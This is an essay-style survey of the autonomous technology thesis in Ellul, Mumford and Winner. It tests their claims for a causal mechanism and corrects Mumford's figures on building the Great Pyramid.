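# The autonomous technology thesis in twentieth-century philosophy of technology

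## What the thesis claims and what would count as a mechanism

The autonomous technology thesis is the claim that technological development follows its own logic and largely escapes human direction. Versions of it appear in much nineteenth- and twentieth-century writing, but three authors worked it out most fully: Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of institutions; Lewis Mumford, an American critic; and Langdon Winner, an American political theorist. All three believed that people build, buy and operate technologies, often for sensible reasons, and then adapt to the results more than they direct them. None of them believed that machines have wills.

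### The tool-use view

All three argued against a belief so ordinary that people rarely state it. This belief, which philosophers call instrumentalism and which can more plainly be called the tool-use view, is that people first choose their ends and then pick neutral means to reach them. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, found three beliefs within it: people know best what they themselves have made, they have firm control over it, and technology is neutral, so the good or harm it does depends on how people use it. He also set out the steps that the view assumes: someone starts with an end in mind, compares a few instruments, uses one of them in the established way, and judges the result by the original end. For example, a person who wants a shelf on the wall chooses a drill over a hammer, uses it to put up the shelf, and then checks that the shelf holds.

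Winner didn't deny that this happens, but he thought it was the exception in societies that depend on very large technical systems. He doubted each of the three beliefs. First, most people understand only a tiny part of the technology their lives depend on, and outside their own field, specialists understand little more than other people do. Second, weapons programmes, motorways and power networks seem to expand with a momentum that makes "controlled application" an odd description. Third, technologies favour some ends over others. Nobody would call industrial machinery neutral towards the ideals of medieval society, for example.

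The doubt about knowledge is plainly correct, but it gives the thesis little support on its own, since a passenger who can't explain a jet engine can still decide where to fly. The doubt about neutrality shows that technologies have effects beyond their users' purposes, but a defender of the tool-use view could accept this and still insist that people remain free to deal with those effects. The thesis therefore depends mostly on the doubt about control, which is also the one whose mechanism is hardest to specify.

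### Three authors and a post-war question

Ellul (1912–1994) spent nearly all his life in Bordeaux. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he discovered Marx in 1930, when his father was often out of work, and turned to Protestant Christianity soon afterwards. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he spent the rest of the war farming and helping the resistance. He then served briefly on the city council and came to believe that politicians are powerless against the bureaucracy. His main book, *La Technique*, appeared in 1954, and hardly anyone in France reviewed it. It found its readers in the United States through the English translation, *The Technological Society* (1964). In a sequel, *The Technological System* (French 1977, English 1980), he wrote that the stage of the "technological society" had passed and that technology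 had become a system.

Mumford (1895–1990) came from literary criticism and social research. He published *Technics and Civilization* in 1934 and returned to the subject, much more pessimistically, in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970). Their central idea is the megamachine, a centrally commanded organization whose working parts are people. In *The First Megamachine*, Mumford called the invention of this "human machine" the supreme feat of ancient kingship. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)* (1970), he dated its assembly to Egypt and Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, which places the origin of the problem thousands of years before the steam engine.

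Winner studied political theory at Berkeley in the 1960s. In his description, the university had defined itself as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. He traced his subject to a December 1964 speech in which the student leader Mario Savio urged his listeners to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. Winner used "autonomous technology" as a general label for every claim that technology is somehow out of human control, and he examined these claims one at a time. When asked whether he thought technology was out of control, he answered that it depended on which claim the questioner meant.

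The question became urgent in the post-war years, when the memory of world war was fresh, the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build nuclear weapons, and television and computers had arrived. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought some two dozen experts to Santa Barbara for a week to discuss technology and human affairs. The editor of the conference papers concluded that people must put technology "in the control of reason". Ellul, who had sent an essay but did not attend, doubted that they still could. *The New Atlantis* records the reactions to his essay. Walter Ong, a Jesuit and professor of English, agreed with much of it but thought it made technology into a Frankenstein's monster. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, attributed Ellul's gloom to too much reading.

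### Technique, technology, determinism

Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, complained instead at Santa Barbara that Ellul's central notion was too broad. Ellul called it *technique*, and he meant all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reasoning and that are as efficient as the knowledge of the time allows. Technique includes machines such as lathes, but also standardized school tests, propaganda and the methods of a personnel department.

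Winner defended the breadth by pointing out that the English word "technology" had broadened in much the same way. Webster's 1909 dictionary defined it roughly as industrial science. The 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture, and everyday usage was already broader than that. Winner divided technology into apparatus (physical devices), organization (factories, bureaucracies, armies and other technical arrangements of people) and networks, which join people and apparatus over long distances. He used "technique" only for skills, procedures and routines, a narrower sense than Ellul's and easy to confuse with it.

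Piel still had a point, because if every deliberate and efficient way of doing anything counts as technique, then "technique is spreading" means nearly the same as "people are becoming more methodical". It is hard to think of an observation that would contradict that claim.

Technological determinism covers two claims, held with varying strength. The first is that technology changes by an internal logic, and the second is that it shapes society. Winner concentrated on the second claim. He wrote that its strongest form needs two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both hypotheses without qualification. One who did was the anthropologist Leslie White, who pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at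 the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, each depending on the one beneath.

The standard reply is that nobody can isolate technology as the primary cause, because climate, religion, markets and politics act at the same time and society also shapes technology. Winner accepted this and kept a weaker version of the thesis, which he took from Marx. Every generation inherits technology it did not choose, which limits what it can do and even what it needs. This claim seems right, and modest enough that most historians could accept it.

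### Three claims that people run together

The autonomous technology thesis adds to determinism the idea that human direction has failed. It therefore contains three separate claims:

1. Technology changes by its own logic.
2. Technology shapes society.
3. Nobody is in control.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. If inventions can only come in a certain order, because each depends on earlier ones, then technology has a logic of its own, but a government could still decide how fast to develop it, or whether to develop it at all. Nineteenth-century China opposed modern technology, and Winner notes that in such cases development had to wait until a colonial power or an internal upheaval removed the opposition.

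Mumford's ancient kings make the opposite case. The megamachine reshaped the lives of everyone inside it, and somebody was very much in command.

Control can also fail where there is no logic at all. Winner used the term "technological drift" for cases where many innovations, each introduced for a narrow reason, interact and produce effects no one foresaw. His example is a supertanker that breaks up and spreads oil along the coast. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis chose to build a fleet of such ships and his designers chose the hulls, but no one chose the spill or the decades of technical and social change that made the accident possible.

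Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. A long list of ways in which the car changed the city supports the second claim, but it does not show whether engineers had to invent the car or whether a city council could have kept it out.

### What the thesis does not claim

Winner compared technology to a car with the driver still at the wheel. He claimed that the relationship between car and driver has gone wrong, and is sometimes not the one that the tool-use view leads people to expect. Hostile readers often take the thesis to be that machines have developed minds of their own. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would acquire a will and make servants of their makers. Winner replied, in effect, that nobody serious had said this, and that no one had written that technical means have become detached from human wants, political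 decisions or individual choices. Even Ellul, whose position Winner considered somewhat extreme, insisted that people are present at each step, "desiring, thinking, deciding, acting".

Ellul also accepted that societies make technical choices. He knew that the United States has a science policy, which funds some research and not other research, and that any particular technique may run into barriers and stall. He claimed that such choices make no difference to the ensemble of techniques as a whole. Examples of individual choices therefore don't refute him, but if every particular decision is compatible with the thesis, a critic can fairly ask what would be incompatible with it.

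It is also unclear how much freedom Ellul meant to leave people. He opened the last chapter of *The Technological Society* by calling it "vanity to pretend" that the technical world "can be checked or guided". Yet he also warned his American readers that events would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together and assert themselves. Winner interpreted the rest of Ellul's argument in light of this warning. On his reading, Ellul, Mumford and the other critics never denied that people could be free, only that they were using their freedom over technology. This reading is charitable and probably the better one, though it is hard to reconcile with the opening of that chapter. Mumford's position is less open to dispute. His publisher presented the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* as an effort to show that the errors of the age are not inevitable and that people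 can overcome them.

### What a mechanism has to say

If people are deciding at every step, something must explain why their decisions add up to a result that they do not direct. Winner noticed that writers on industrialization tend to leave out this explanation. They describe industrialization as an unstoppable process, which the economist Clark Kerr called "successful, all-embracing, irreversible", but also as a series of free choices by inventors, investors and governments. Both descriptions can be true of the same events, but a writer who uses both needs to explain how the choices produce the process.

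Philosophers in this tradition have a particular weakness here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* places Ellul, Mumford and Winner among authors who approach technology from the humanities and social sciences, and who tend to treat it as a black box, a single thing whose insides they leave closed. A mechanism is what one finds on opening the box. An account that supplies one should be able to answer five questions:

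1. **Who acts?** The account has to name the people or organizations whose decisions make up the outcome. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, objected to talk of captive mankind on just this ground: "Men may be captives, but only of other men."
2. **What pushes them?** It might be profit, fear of a rival, an order from above, professional habit or the upkeep of something they already own.
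3. **Why does the push survive individual objection?** Somebody will see the problem and refuse to go along. The account has to say what happens then.
4. **Where does it stop?** A push that operates everywhere and always is usually a sign that the author has described a trend and given it a name.
5. **What evidence would count against it?**

The historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" that lacks a mechanism, because it includes no actors and no reasons for anyone to act. He observed that the world's coal output, measured as usable power, had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he inferred that this growth would not slow to suit anyone. Winner remarked that Adams would have done better to point to America's growing population, its new industrial cities and the shrinking frontier. Those explanations imply limits, since populations can stop growing and frontiers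 can run out.

A much smaller case is a better example. Winner takes it from a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi of the Sevettijärvi region in Finland, who were reindeer herders, replaced their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles. A schoolteacher brought the first machine to the region for fishing trips. Herders saw that it would let them do the annual roundup all at once, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The reindeer went wild. The herds also had fewer calves, possibly because the mechanized drives strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, so many families sold their animals and left herding, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became hierarchical.

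The actors in this case are herding families, who first took up snowmobiles to make the roundup faster. Once the reindeer had gone wild, only organized groups of snowmobiles could round them up, so a family that preferred skis could no longer manage its herd. One family's refusal affected only its own income. A decision by the whole community to keep up winter herding might have worked, though there is no sign that anyone saw the need in time. If some families had stayed with skis and kept their herds and incomes, that would have counted against the account.

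The account explains how snowmobiles reshaped a society, and how people who chose every step got an outcome that none of them had chosen. It does not explain why anyone designed snowmobiles or why the machines kept improving, so it does not support the claim that technology changes by its own logic.

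## How technique selects itself in Ellul's account

Anyone who claims that technology changes by its own logic has to explain how one method replaces another. Ellul does this in the second chapter of *The Technological Society*, which describes six characteristics of modern technique: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, the necessary linking of techniques, universalism and autonomy.

Ellul didn't think this process had always been under way. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that, in his view, people in earlier societies used techniques in only a few areas of life, had few means to choose from and made little effort to perfect them, and methods spread slowly if at all. Around the end of the eighteenth century, five conditions coincided, which Ellul attributed to chance: a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, a suitable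 economy, a society flexible enough to be rearranged, and a clear intention to use technique.

Ellul's account therefore has a starting date and a list of conditions, unlike Henry Adams's law of acceleration. But Ellul made little use of these conditions. If the process began because five conditions coincided, it might slow when one of them lapses, for example when populations stop growing. The Canadian philosopher George Grant, whom Heystee cites, counted this neglect of origins among the book's main weaknesses.

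### The six characteristics

Automatism is Ellul's claim that calculation settles the choice between two technical methods, leaving nothing for anyone to decide. He compared it to seeing that four is greater than three, which is not a matter of preference. He wrote that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, the operation is no longer an object of choice. He added that technical methods drive out all others. In his view, a person who keeps using traditional or moral means will lose to technical methods, while a person who adopts technical means will win but give up his freedom to choose.

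Of the six characteristics, automatism comes closest to explaining how one technique prevails over others. In Ellul's account, people compare methods, a measured advantage pushes them to adopt one, and those who refuse it are defeated. The surgical example is weaker than he thought, because patients refuse operations and surgeons disagree about when to operate. He could correctly have made the more modest claim that once an operation exists, somebody has to defend the decision to do without it.

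Self-augmentation means that technique grows almost without decisive human intervention. In Ellul's view, great inventors matter less than thousands of small improvements by anonymous people. He stated two laws of this growth. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and it tends to grow geometrically because each discovery makes several others possible. The internal combustion engine, for example, made the car and the submarine possible.

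The law of irreversibility only describes a pattern, while the law of growth partly explains one, since new methods often come from combining old ones. Going from ten methods to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. If one counts combinations of any size, the total roughly doubles with every method added, which is the kind of growth Ellul had in mind. But most combinations are useless, and neither law explains who searches for the good ones, who pays for the search, or why they do so.

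Ellul used "monism" to mean that all techniques share the same features and form a single whole, so people can't keep the good ones and discard the bad. He gave the example of atomic energy, arguing that research had to produce the bomb before it could produce power stations. The history doesn't support this. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a working reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. The bomb came before power stations because governments at war were paying for the research, not because the technology required that order.

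Ellul's other example is better. To be sure of catching criminals, the police have to watch everyone, so each improvement in their methods extends surveillance to people who have done nothing. This works as an explanation because it identifies an actor and a goal and shows why the goal leads to a result few people would have asked for. But Ellul needed an explanation that applied to every technique, and this one covers only the police.

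The necessary linking of techniques is the claim that each technique creates a problem that only another technique can solve. Ellul took his example from the English textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, and they ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny eventually produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright then built his power loom. At each step, somebody stood to gain by removing a bottleneck. This does explain the sequence, and economic historians give much the same account.

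The word "necessary" is harder to defend. Cartwright patented his loom in 1785, more than fifty years after the shuttle. A shortage of yarn gives people a reason to look for a solution, but it doesn't determine which solution they find or guarantee that they find one. Ellul also stretched the idea well beyond machines. He argued that life in industrial cities was hard enough to make mass entertainment indispensable, and that this need led to the film industry. That may be so, but people might have gone to the cinema even if city life had been easier.

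Universalism mostly describes the spread of technique to every country and into every kind of activity. Ellul named trade and war as the main ways it spreads. War could help explain the spread, since a country that loses to a better-equipped enemy has an obvious reason to copy the enemy's methods, but Ellul did not ask whether techniques would have spread without war.

Autonomy means that technique has become independent of economics, politics and morality. One example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" and treated the factory as a closed organism with its own ends. Another is the police, who in Ellul's view must be independent to be efficient. In *The Technological System*, Ellul made the stronger claim that technology "maps its own route" and is an end in itself. The other five characteristics are supposed to lead to this conclusion, which adds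 no mechanism of its own. The police example even weakens the claim, because a government that grants a police force independence can usually take it back.

Ellul constantly wrote that technique does this or requires that. Heystee thinks he didn't mean that technique exists apart from the people and machines that carry it out, and so tries to rewrite his sentences with people as their subjects. This is a simple way to test which of these claims explain anything. Automatism is easy to rewrite: people who compare methods by calculation choose the one that measures best. The linking of techniques can be rewritten too. Heystee admits that the rewriting isn't always possible, least of all for autonomy, which is roughly what one would expect if autonomy is a summary of other claims and has no actors of its own.

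### A choice between two methods

Ellul's argument depends mostly on automatism, which can be seen in a factory's choice between old and new machines. Ellul described this choice in the introduction to *The Technological System*, drawing on Georges Seurat's study of how factories had changed. A large modern machine costs less to buy and run than two old ones, and it produces as much as both together.

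Suppose an old machine makes 100 parts a day at a total cost of £10, or 10p a part, with the purchase price spread over its working life. A new machine makes 200 parts a day for £15, or 7.5p a part, worked out the same way. The factory's engineer calculates both figures and recommends the new machine, and the manager signs the order.

Ellul would say that nobody chose the factory's new machine, although most people would say the manager did. The engineer did a calculation and the manager accepted the answer. The factory would have bought the same machine if somebody else had held either job, so the character and wishes of these two people do not explain the purchase. Heystee quotes Ellul's phrase that the human being has become "a device for recording effects and results".

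This is partly right, because when anyone would have made the same decision, it is reasonable to look for its cause in the situation and not in the person. The same reasoning applies to governments. Ellul described how Soviet planners had come to accept that forecasting must come before the plan, so that politicians could choose only among options that experts had already found possible and useful. On his account, the experts had made the decision even though the politicians still voted.

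Part of the claim, however, is true by definition. As Heystee explains it, work is technical only to the extent that calculation determines it, and someone who makes a meaningful choice is to that extent not doing technical work. It follows that no technical decision involves a meaningful choice. How many of the decisions that matter have become technical in this sense is an empirical question. Ellul thought that nearly all of them had, and that the exceptions were becoming rarer and less important.

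### One measure and a penalty

The calculation settles the choice only if everyone involved agrees on what to measure. The engineer measured cost per part. Suppose each machine breaks down one day in twenty. Average output is the same with two old machines as with one large one. But if the old machines fail independently, both are down on the same day only about one day in 400, whereas the factory with one large machine stops completely one day in twenty.

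Suppose also that a day without any output costs the factory £200, because its customers have to stop work too. Spread over all working days, that adds £10 a day to the cost of the new machine and 50p to the cost of the old pair. The new machine now costs £25 a day and the old pair £20.50, so the old pair is cheaper. The two options cost the same when a stoppage costs about £105. The choice of machine therefore depends on someone's decision about whether to count stoppages and what price to put on them.

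Ellul knew that the new factories were fragile. He repeats Seurat's observation that the old factory kept stocks of parts between its workshops, so trouble in one didn't affect the others. The new factory has a continuous flow of material, no stocks and often a single control room, and it depends on staff who will neither strike nor sabotage it, because either would do immense damage. An engineer could include these risks in the calculation, but the calculation itself can't determine whether they should be included.

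The difficulty increases as the decision gets larger. Two engines of the same type may differ only in how much fuel they burn, but two ways of running a school differ in exam results, in what the children come to care about, and in how many teachers resign, and there is no formula for weighing these against each other. Ellul could reply that technical societies solve this problem by ignoring whatever they can't measure, which is often true and one of his best observations. But then the important step is somebody's choice of exam results as the measure, which automatism doesn't explain.

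The argument also needs a penalty for rejecting the more efficient technique. Suppose a factory manager knows that a new machine is cheaper but keeps the old ones because the workers like them. If the factory has competitors, they can undercut it, and it may eventually close. If it has no competitors, or belongs to a monastery that needs only enough income to maintain its buildings, little happens. The calculation is the same in each case, so the penalty depends on the factory's surroundings. Ellul's talk of certain defeat assumes competition without explaining what creates it. He also conceded that capitalist firms sometimes hold back an efficient method because it doesn't pay, which suggests that the pressure can also work against efficient techniques.

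Ellul's own examples from politics further weaken his account. He blamed "all the great technological errors" on governments, which take one of several possible trends and make it compulsory. He cited the choice of oil over coal for heating and over dams for electricity. He also noted that most of the electronic methods of fighting in Vietnam had been known for a long time, and cited President Nixon's doctrine of automating wherever possible as an example of the role politics plays. If several trends were possible, calculation had not settled which to follow, and if governments could impose the wrong one on an entire country, they were making a choice. Ellul wanted to show that politicians do harm when they interfere with technique, but it is hard to see how they could interfere with something that escapes human direction.

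### Technology as a system

*The Technological System* focuses less on single choices and more on the connections between techniques. Ellul defined a system as a set of elements so related that a change in one affects the whole, and a change in the whole affects each element. The elements also combine more readily with one another than with anything outside. He thought that modern technology fit this definition but had not when he wrote *The Technological Society*, because techniques were then growing everywhere but separately.

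The mechanization of office work illustrates Ellul's account. In his view, machines connect the office to other techniques, the administration changes to suit them, and after a while the equipment determines how the office works. Most people assume instead that the administration exists first and adds machines to help it do its work. In one small example, French ministries had each paid their own staff, and Ellul expected a single computer in a separate agency to take over payroll for all of them.

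Computers had a special place in Ellul's argument because they could coordinate systems that no committee could. The railways, the telephone network, the air traffic system and the electricity grid had all grown step by step, without long-term planning, and computers could coordinate them by passing information directly from one to another. Ellul compared computers to a nervous system but warned readers not to take the comparison further. He dismissed stories about thinking robots. The translating machines of the day had by most accounts failed, and he judged that computers had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". That judgement is now badly out of date, but his argument about coordination did not depend on it.

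With the idea of the system, Ellul could better explain why people can't just refuse a technique. He argued that when a new device appears, the system already has a gap that it fits, and this gap determines how people will use it, even though they discuss adopting it as if they were free to refuse. He expected computers, for example, to strengthen centralization and the power of technicians, because they were arriving in countries where governments were already centralizing and technicians already held power. He thought computers might spread information and make politics more democratic, as people hoped, if they arrived in a desert, at the very beginning of a society.

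This is a more plausible mechanism than automatism, since it doesn't require a single best method. An airline that wants to fly into a busy airport has to buy equipment that works with the airport's, even if it thinks that equipment is inferior. The account can also be tested, because it implies that the pressure is strongest where connections are dense and very weak for someone living in isolation.

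Ellul was less clear about how self-contained the system is. He wrote that it is not closed, that it does not evolve only by an internal logic, and that chance plays a large part in it. Some pages later he wrote that it "evolves by its own logic". Most of his evidence supports only the first statement, which is much weaker. Lovasz (2023) argues for the stronger claim in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to describe technology as a self-referential system, autonomous from human beings and from the other systems that make up society.

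### The absence of feedback

Ellul argued that the technological system lacks feedback, by which he meant correction that changes the process that produced an error. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating off when the room gets too warm. When something goes wrong in the technological system, the system adds a remedy and carries on as before. Ellul called such remedies compensations.

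Ellul's clearest example is housing. French builders put up cheap estates that met the economic standards of the time but were, in his judgement, disastrous for the people who lived in them. Correcting the problem at its source would have required new standards, whereas compensating for it means sending in social workers while building continues. According to Ellul, builders had put up the same kind of housing for twenty years because too many decisions and devices depended on it for anyone to start again. He also cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and a waste incinerator at Pau in south-western France as projects that people completed after they could see that the result would be bad. He quoted the British environmentalist Edward Goldsmith on how such commitments prolong themselves, as when farmers who start using chemical fertilizer have to keep using it and countries that start spraying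 DDT against malaria have to keep spraying.

Ellul thought technology could probably deal with some of the problems it causes, such as pollution, unemployment and population growth, because people can state these in technical terms and work on them with existing methods. He thought it could not deal with the loss of natural rhythms, the decline of moral judgement or the endless growth of complexity. To solve those, people would have to change the process from its origin.

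Ellul attributed the technological system's lack of feedback to the kind of information it uses. The system runs on data about itself, such as costs, speeds and volumes. Its worst effects appear elsewhere, in families, landscapes or states of mind, and often nobody can measure them. Even when somebody records these effects, nothing changes until a person takes that information back to where the process starts and acts on it, which computers can't do by themselves. Ellul concluded that feedback would require human intervention from outside the system, which an autonomous technology excludes.

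This repairs a weakness in the argument about automatism. If the builders of a housing estate compare designs only by cost per flat, they will keep choosing the cheapest design however miserable the tenants are, even if no one involved is wicked or stupid. An observer could also check this by finding out what information reaches the people who set the standards and whether the standards change when that information changes.

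The evidence for Ellul's claim that the technical system lacks feedback is mixed. In March 1973, four years before his book came out in French, the housing minister Olivier Guichard issued a circular against building any more large estates, largely because of their effects on residents. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Concorde fits Ellul's description better, because the British and French governments kept paying for it long after its commercial prospects had collapsed. But airlines bought very few of the aircraft, and no supersonic successor followed. In each case, information from outside did reach the source, though only after a great deal of damage or expense. Such slow feedback is a serious problem, but a different one from having no feedback.

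### Whether the account explains too much

Ellul could answer that nothing essential had changed, since builders moved on to other kinds of housing and farmers to other pesticides, and the system had merely compensated again. Answers like this are why some philosophers lost patience with him. Hans Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral*, objected that such an account explains nothing because it can explain any outcome.

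In *The Technological System*, Ellul fits apparent counterexamples into his account. He treated centralization as a result of technology, but when France began to give powers to its regions, he argued that regional government suited technological growth better and was therefore also a product of it. He treated conformity as a sign of the system's power and nonconformity as something the system needs in order to progress. He gave little weight to engineers' long hair and bell-bottoms because they were still doing their engineering. He argued that films warning against technology help people accept it, since real technology looks gentle by comparison. He took the survival of local cultures as evidence of the system's flexibility.

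Each of these remarks is clever, and some are probably right, but together they leave very little that could count against Ellul. His theory gives no reason to expect regional government in France to succeed or to fail, because it fits both outcomes. If regional government had failed, he could have said that technology centralizes, and when it succeeded, he could say that technology had become flexible.

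Oberdiek also complained that Ellul treats technology as a person. Walter Ong had already made this complaint at Santa Barbara, and a review of *The Technological Society* in *Reason* called the personification of technique essential to Ellul's thesis and described technique as "his own personal demon". The more serious charge is that this style conceals gaps in the argument. A sentence such as "technique eliminates whatever is not technical" sounds complete, but rewriting it with people as the subject raises the question of who is eliminating what, and why.

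Ellul anticipated this objection and granted that it was accurate as far as it went. Technology exists only because people invent it, run it and make choices about it. He wrote that he set these people aside on purpose, as a physicist sets aside friction to find a law and puts it back in afterwards. The sociologist Max Weber had similarly described bureaucracy as a structure of rules and ranks, and his critics had replied that real offices are full of friendships, feuds and people who ignore the rules. Ellul thought both sides were right. He wanted to describe facts like the law that requires officials to sit a civil service examination, which exists however they experience the examination. He allowed for individual initiative but rejected the idea that everything comes down to it. As for the demon, he wrote that the system "has no intention and no objective".

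He had taken the same position in the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, where he denied being a fatalist and said he was describing social facts and probable tendencies. He thought that individuals have an inner freedom, but that their separate acts make no visible difference at the most general level of analysis. Late in life he was still protesting, in *The Technological Bluff* (French 1988, English 1990), that people who preferred the soothing language of advertising had labelled him an enemy of technique.

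This defence works well against the charge of personification, since no single person causes unemployment, yet economists can study it as a social fact without imagining that it has a mind. It works less well against the charge of explaining everything. Physicists can leave out friction because they can put it back and predict, to a few decimal places, how far the ball will roll. Ellul promised that one could put human choices back in the same way, but he never said how large a disturbance would have to be before it counted against the tendency. The word "tendency" is also looser than he needs. If it still applies after any number of exceptions, the description is hard to refute because it has very little content.

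### Copying without an essence

The philosopher David Roden tried to keep what is useful in Ellul while giving up the part that attracts this criticism. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he dropped the idea that all techniques share an essence, such as the pursuit of efficiency, and impose it on the people who use them. He started instead from the fact that people can copy a technique from one setting into another. A method that works in one place will often work elsewhere for people with different aims, and nothing in the method determines what they will do with it.

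The snowmobiles of Sevettijärvi fit this description well, although they are not Roden's example. In the reindeer roundup, the machine did something that neither its manufacturer nor the teacher who first brought one had in mind. The technique had different effects in its new surroundings, and this can be explained without assuming a drive towards efficiency throughout.

Copying also supplies the actors missing from the idea of self-augmentation. People borrow a method because it is useful to them, adapt it, and so create a new version for others to borrow. As a technique spreads to more settings, people are likely to try combining it with more of the techniques already there. One person's refusal makes little difference, since copies exist elsewhere. On this account, techniques should change more slowly where people are isolated, where firms or armies keep their methods secret, and where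 a skill takes so long to learn that few can copy it. Historians could test this by looking for counterexamples, in which contact increased but invention did not.

Ellul wanted to explain why technical societies become more alike and why efficiency pushes other values aside. Roden's version loses both explanations, because copying alone implies neither. People could borrow each other's methods and use them to become more different. His version is best at explaining why nobody can foresee what a technique will eventually do, but that doesn't amount to a loss of control. A government that can't predict how doctors will use a new drug can still withdraw it if it learns that patients are falling ill.

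## How the megamachine is assembled and kept running in Mumford's account

Ellul's account is weakest at identifying the people who drive technology forward. Mumford started with them in *The First Megamachine*. A king gives an order, and thousands of people carry it out as if they were parts of one machine. Mumford meant the comparison literally. The engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, roughly, as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that works under human control to transmit motion and do work. The definition doesn't require the parts to be metal, so a gang hauling a block up a ramp satisfies it as long as each man does only his own job, on command.

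### Turning people into parts

Assembling so many people was difficult because villagers had fields of their own and no obvious reason to build anything for a distant ruler. Mumford (1967) argued in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)* that force alone could not have done it. In his view, kingship came from an alliance between hunting chieftains, who exacted tribute, and the keepers of important shrines. The shrine gave people a reason to obey, since a king who spoke for a god could demand things that no leader of a hunting band would have dared to ask. Temple and palace officials also stored the surplus grain behind walls, and whoever handed it out could control the people who depended on it.

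The priests contributed knowledge as well as sanctity. They kept the calendar, followed the stars and interpreted omens. Mumford thought they had to keep this knowledge secret, because people who could check their predictions would notice the mistakes. He saw the Pentagon's scientists and game theorists as their successors, and thought they were not much more reliable than men who read entrails.

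Between the king and the workers stood a bureaucracy, which Mumford called the transmission gear. Until then a ruler's power had reached about as far as his voice. Scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses carried his orders across a whole country, collected the taxes that supported the work, and rounded up the workers. A good official originated no orders and passed down those he received unchanged, whatever he knew about local conditions. Written orders made it possible to show afterwards who had failed to obey. Soldiers and overseers punished the disobedient, sometimes with mutilation or death. One Hittite law that Mumford quotes had masters kill a servant who vexed them, or injure his nose, eyes or ears.

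All this left a worker with little reason to do anything except his task. *Mind Over Matter*, The New Republic's review of the 1967 volume, quotes Mumford's remark that the ideal staff would be "celibates", free of family responsibilities, communal institutions and ordinary affections. One such person can easily replace another.

Mumford also explained why the projects got so big. No bureaucracy could supervise a thousand small workshops, each with its own traditions and pride, so royal control worked only on large, uniform tasks. Every success also made the next order easier to give, because a finished pyramid seemed to prove the king's divine power.

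Mumford's mechanism is better than most of what Ellul offered. It includes actors with motives and consequences for people who refuse, and it has a limit, because farming villages resisted incorporation. Mumford noted in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that even the Roman Empire, once it had broken resistance and collected its taxes, left local communities a good deal of autonomy in religion and government.

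### The Great Pyramid

Mumford's main evidence was the Great Pyramid of Giza, the tomb of the pharaoh Khufu. It measures 755 feet along each side and originally stood 481 feet high. Its builders had ramps, levers and sledges but, he believed, no wheels or pulleys, yet they placed a fifty-ton slab over the burial chamber. The accuracy impressed him even more. He reported that the four sides differ by only 7.9 inches, that the rock bed is little more than half an inch off level, and that the joints between blocks are a ten-thousandth of an inch wide. He argued that ordinary village cooperation could never have achieved this, so the builders must have worked as a machine. He put its size at 100,000 men, whom officials drafted from the farms every three months, and its power at about 10,000 horsepower. That is a tenth of a horsepower per man, about right for someone labouring all day.

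Some of these figures are wrong. Flinders Petrie, who surveyed the pyramid in the early 1880s, found that joints in the outer casing averaged about a fiftieth of an inch, two hundred times Mumford's figure, and that the blocks inside fit much more loosely. The workforce was also smaller than 100,000, a figure that comes from the Greek historian Herodotus, who heard it from his guides some two thousand years after the pyramid was built. In *Builders of the Pyramids*, Hawass and Lehner (1997) put recent estimates closer to 20,000.

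By a rough calculation, 20,000 workers would have been enough. IEEE Spectrum (2020) gives the pyramid's volume as 2.6 million cubic metres and the time available as roughly twenty years, which comes to about 360 cubic metres a day. With 20,000 workers, each group of 56 would have had to quarry, move and lay one cubic metre of stone a day, or about two and a half tonnes. If the whole workforce changed every three months, as many as 80,000 people might have served in a year. Mumford's number therefore isn't absurd as a count of everyone involved, but it is much too high for the number working at once. A workforce of 20,000 gave the machine about 2,000 horsepower, roughly as much as one diesel locomotive.

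Archaeologists have corrected Mumford's picture of the workers more seriously. In 1964 he wrote that such feats rested on "ruthless physical coercion, forced labor and slavery". Smithsonian Magazine's *35 Who Made a Difference*, a profile of the archaeologist Mark Lehner, describes a few thousand skilled, well-paid craftsmen and the manual labourers who worked alongside them, all well fed. Lehner's team found signs of enough cattle, sheep and goats to give 6,000 to 7,000 people meat every day. In PBS's *Excavating the Lost City*, he explains that people came from villages and towns throughout Egypt, probably lived in barracks for weeks or months of the year, and then rotated out, "almost like military service". More recently, The Jerusalem Post reported on red-ochre inscriptions above the King's Chamber that record the names of rotating gangs and the days they worked. The find supports the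 view that paid seasonal crews built the pyramid.

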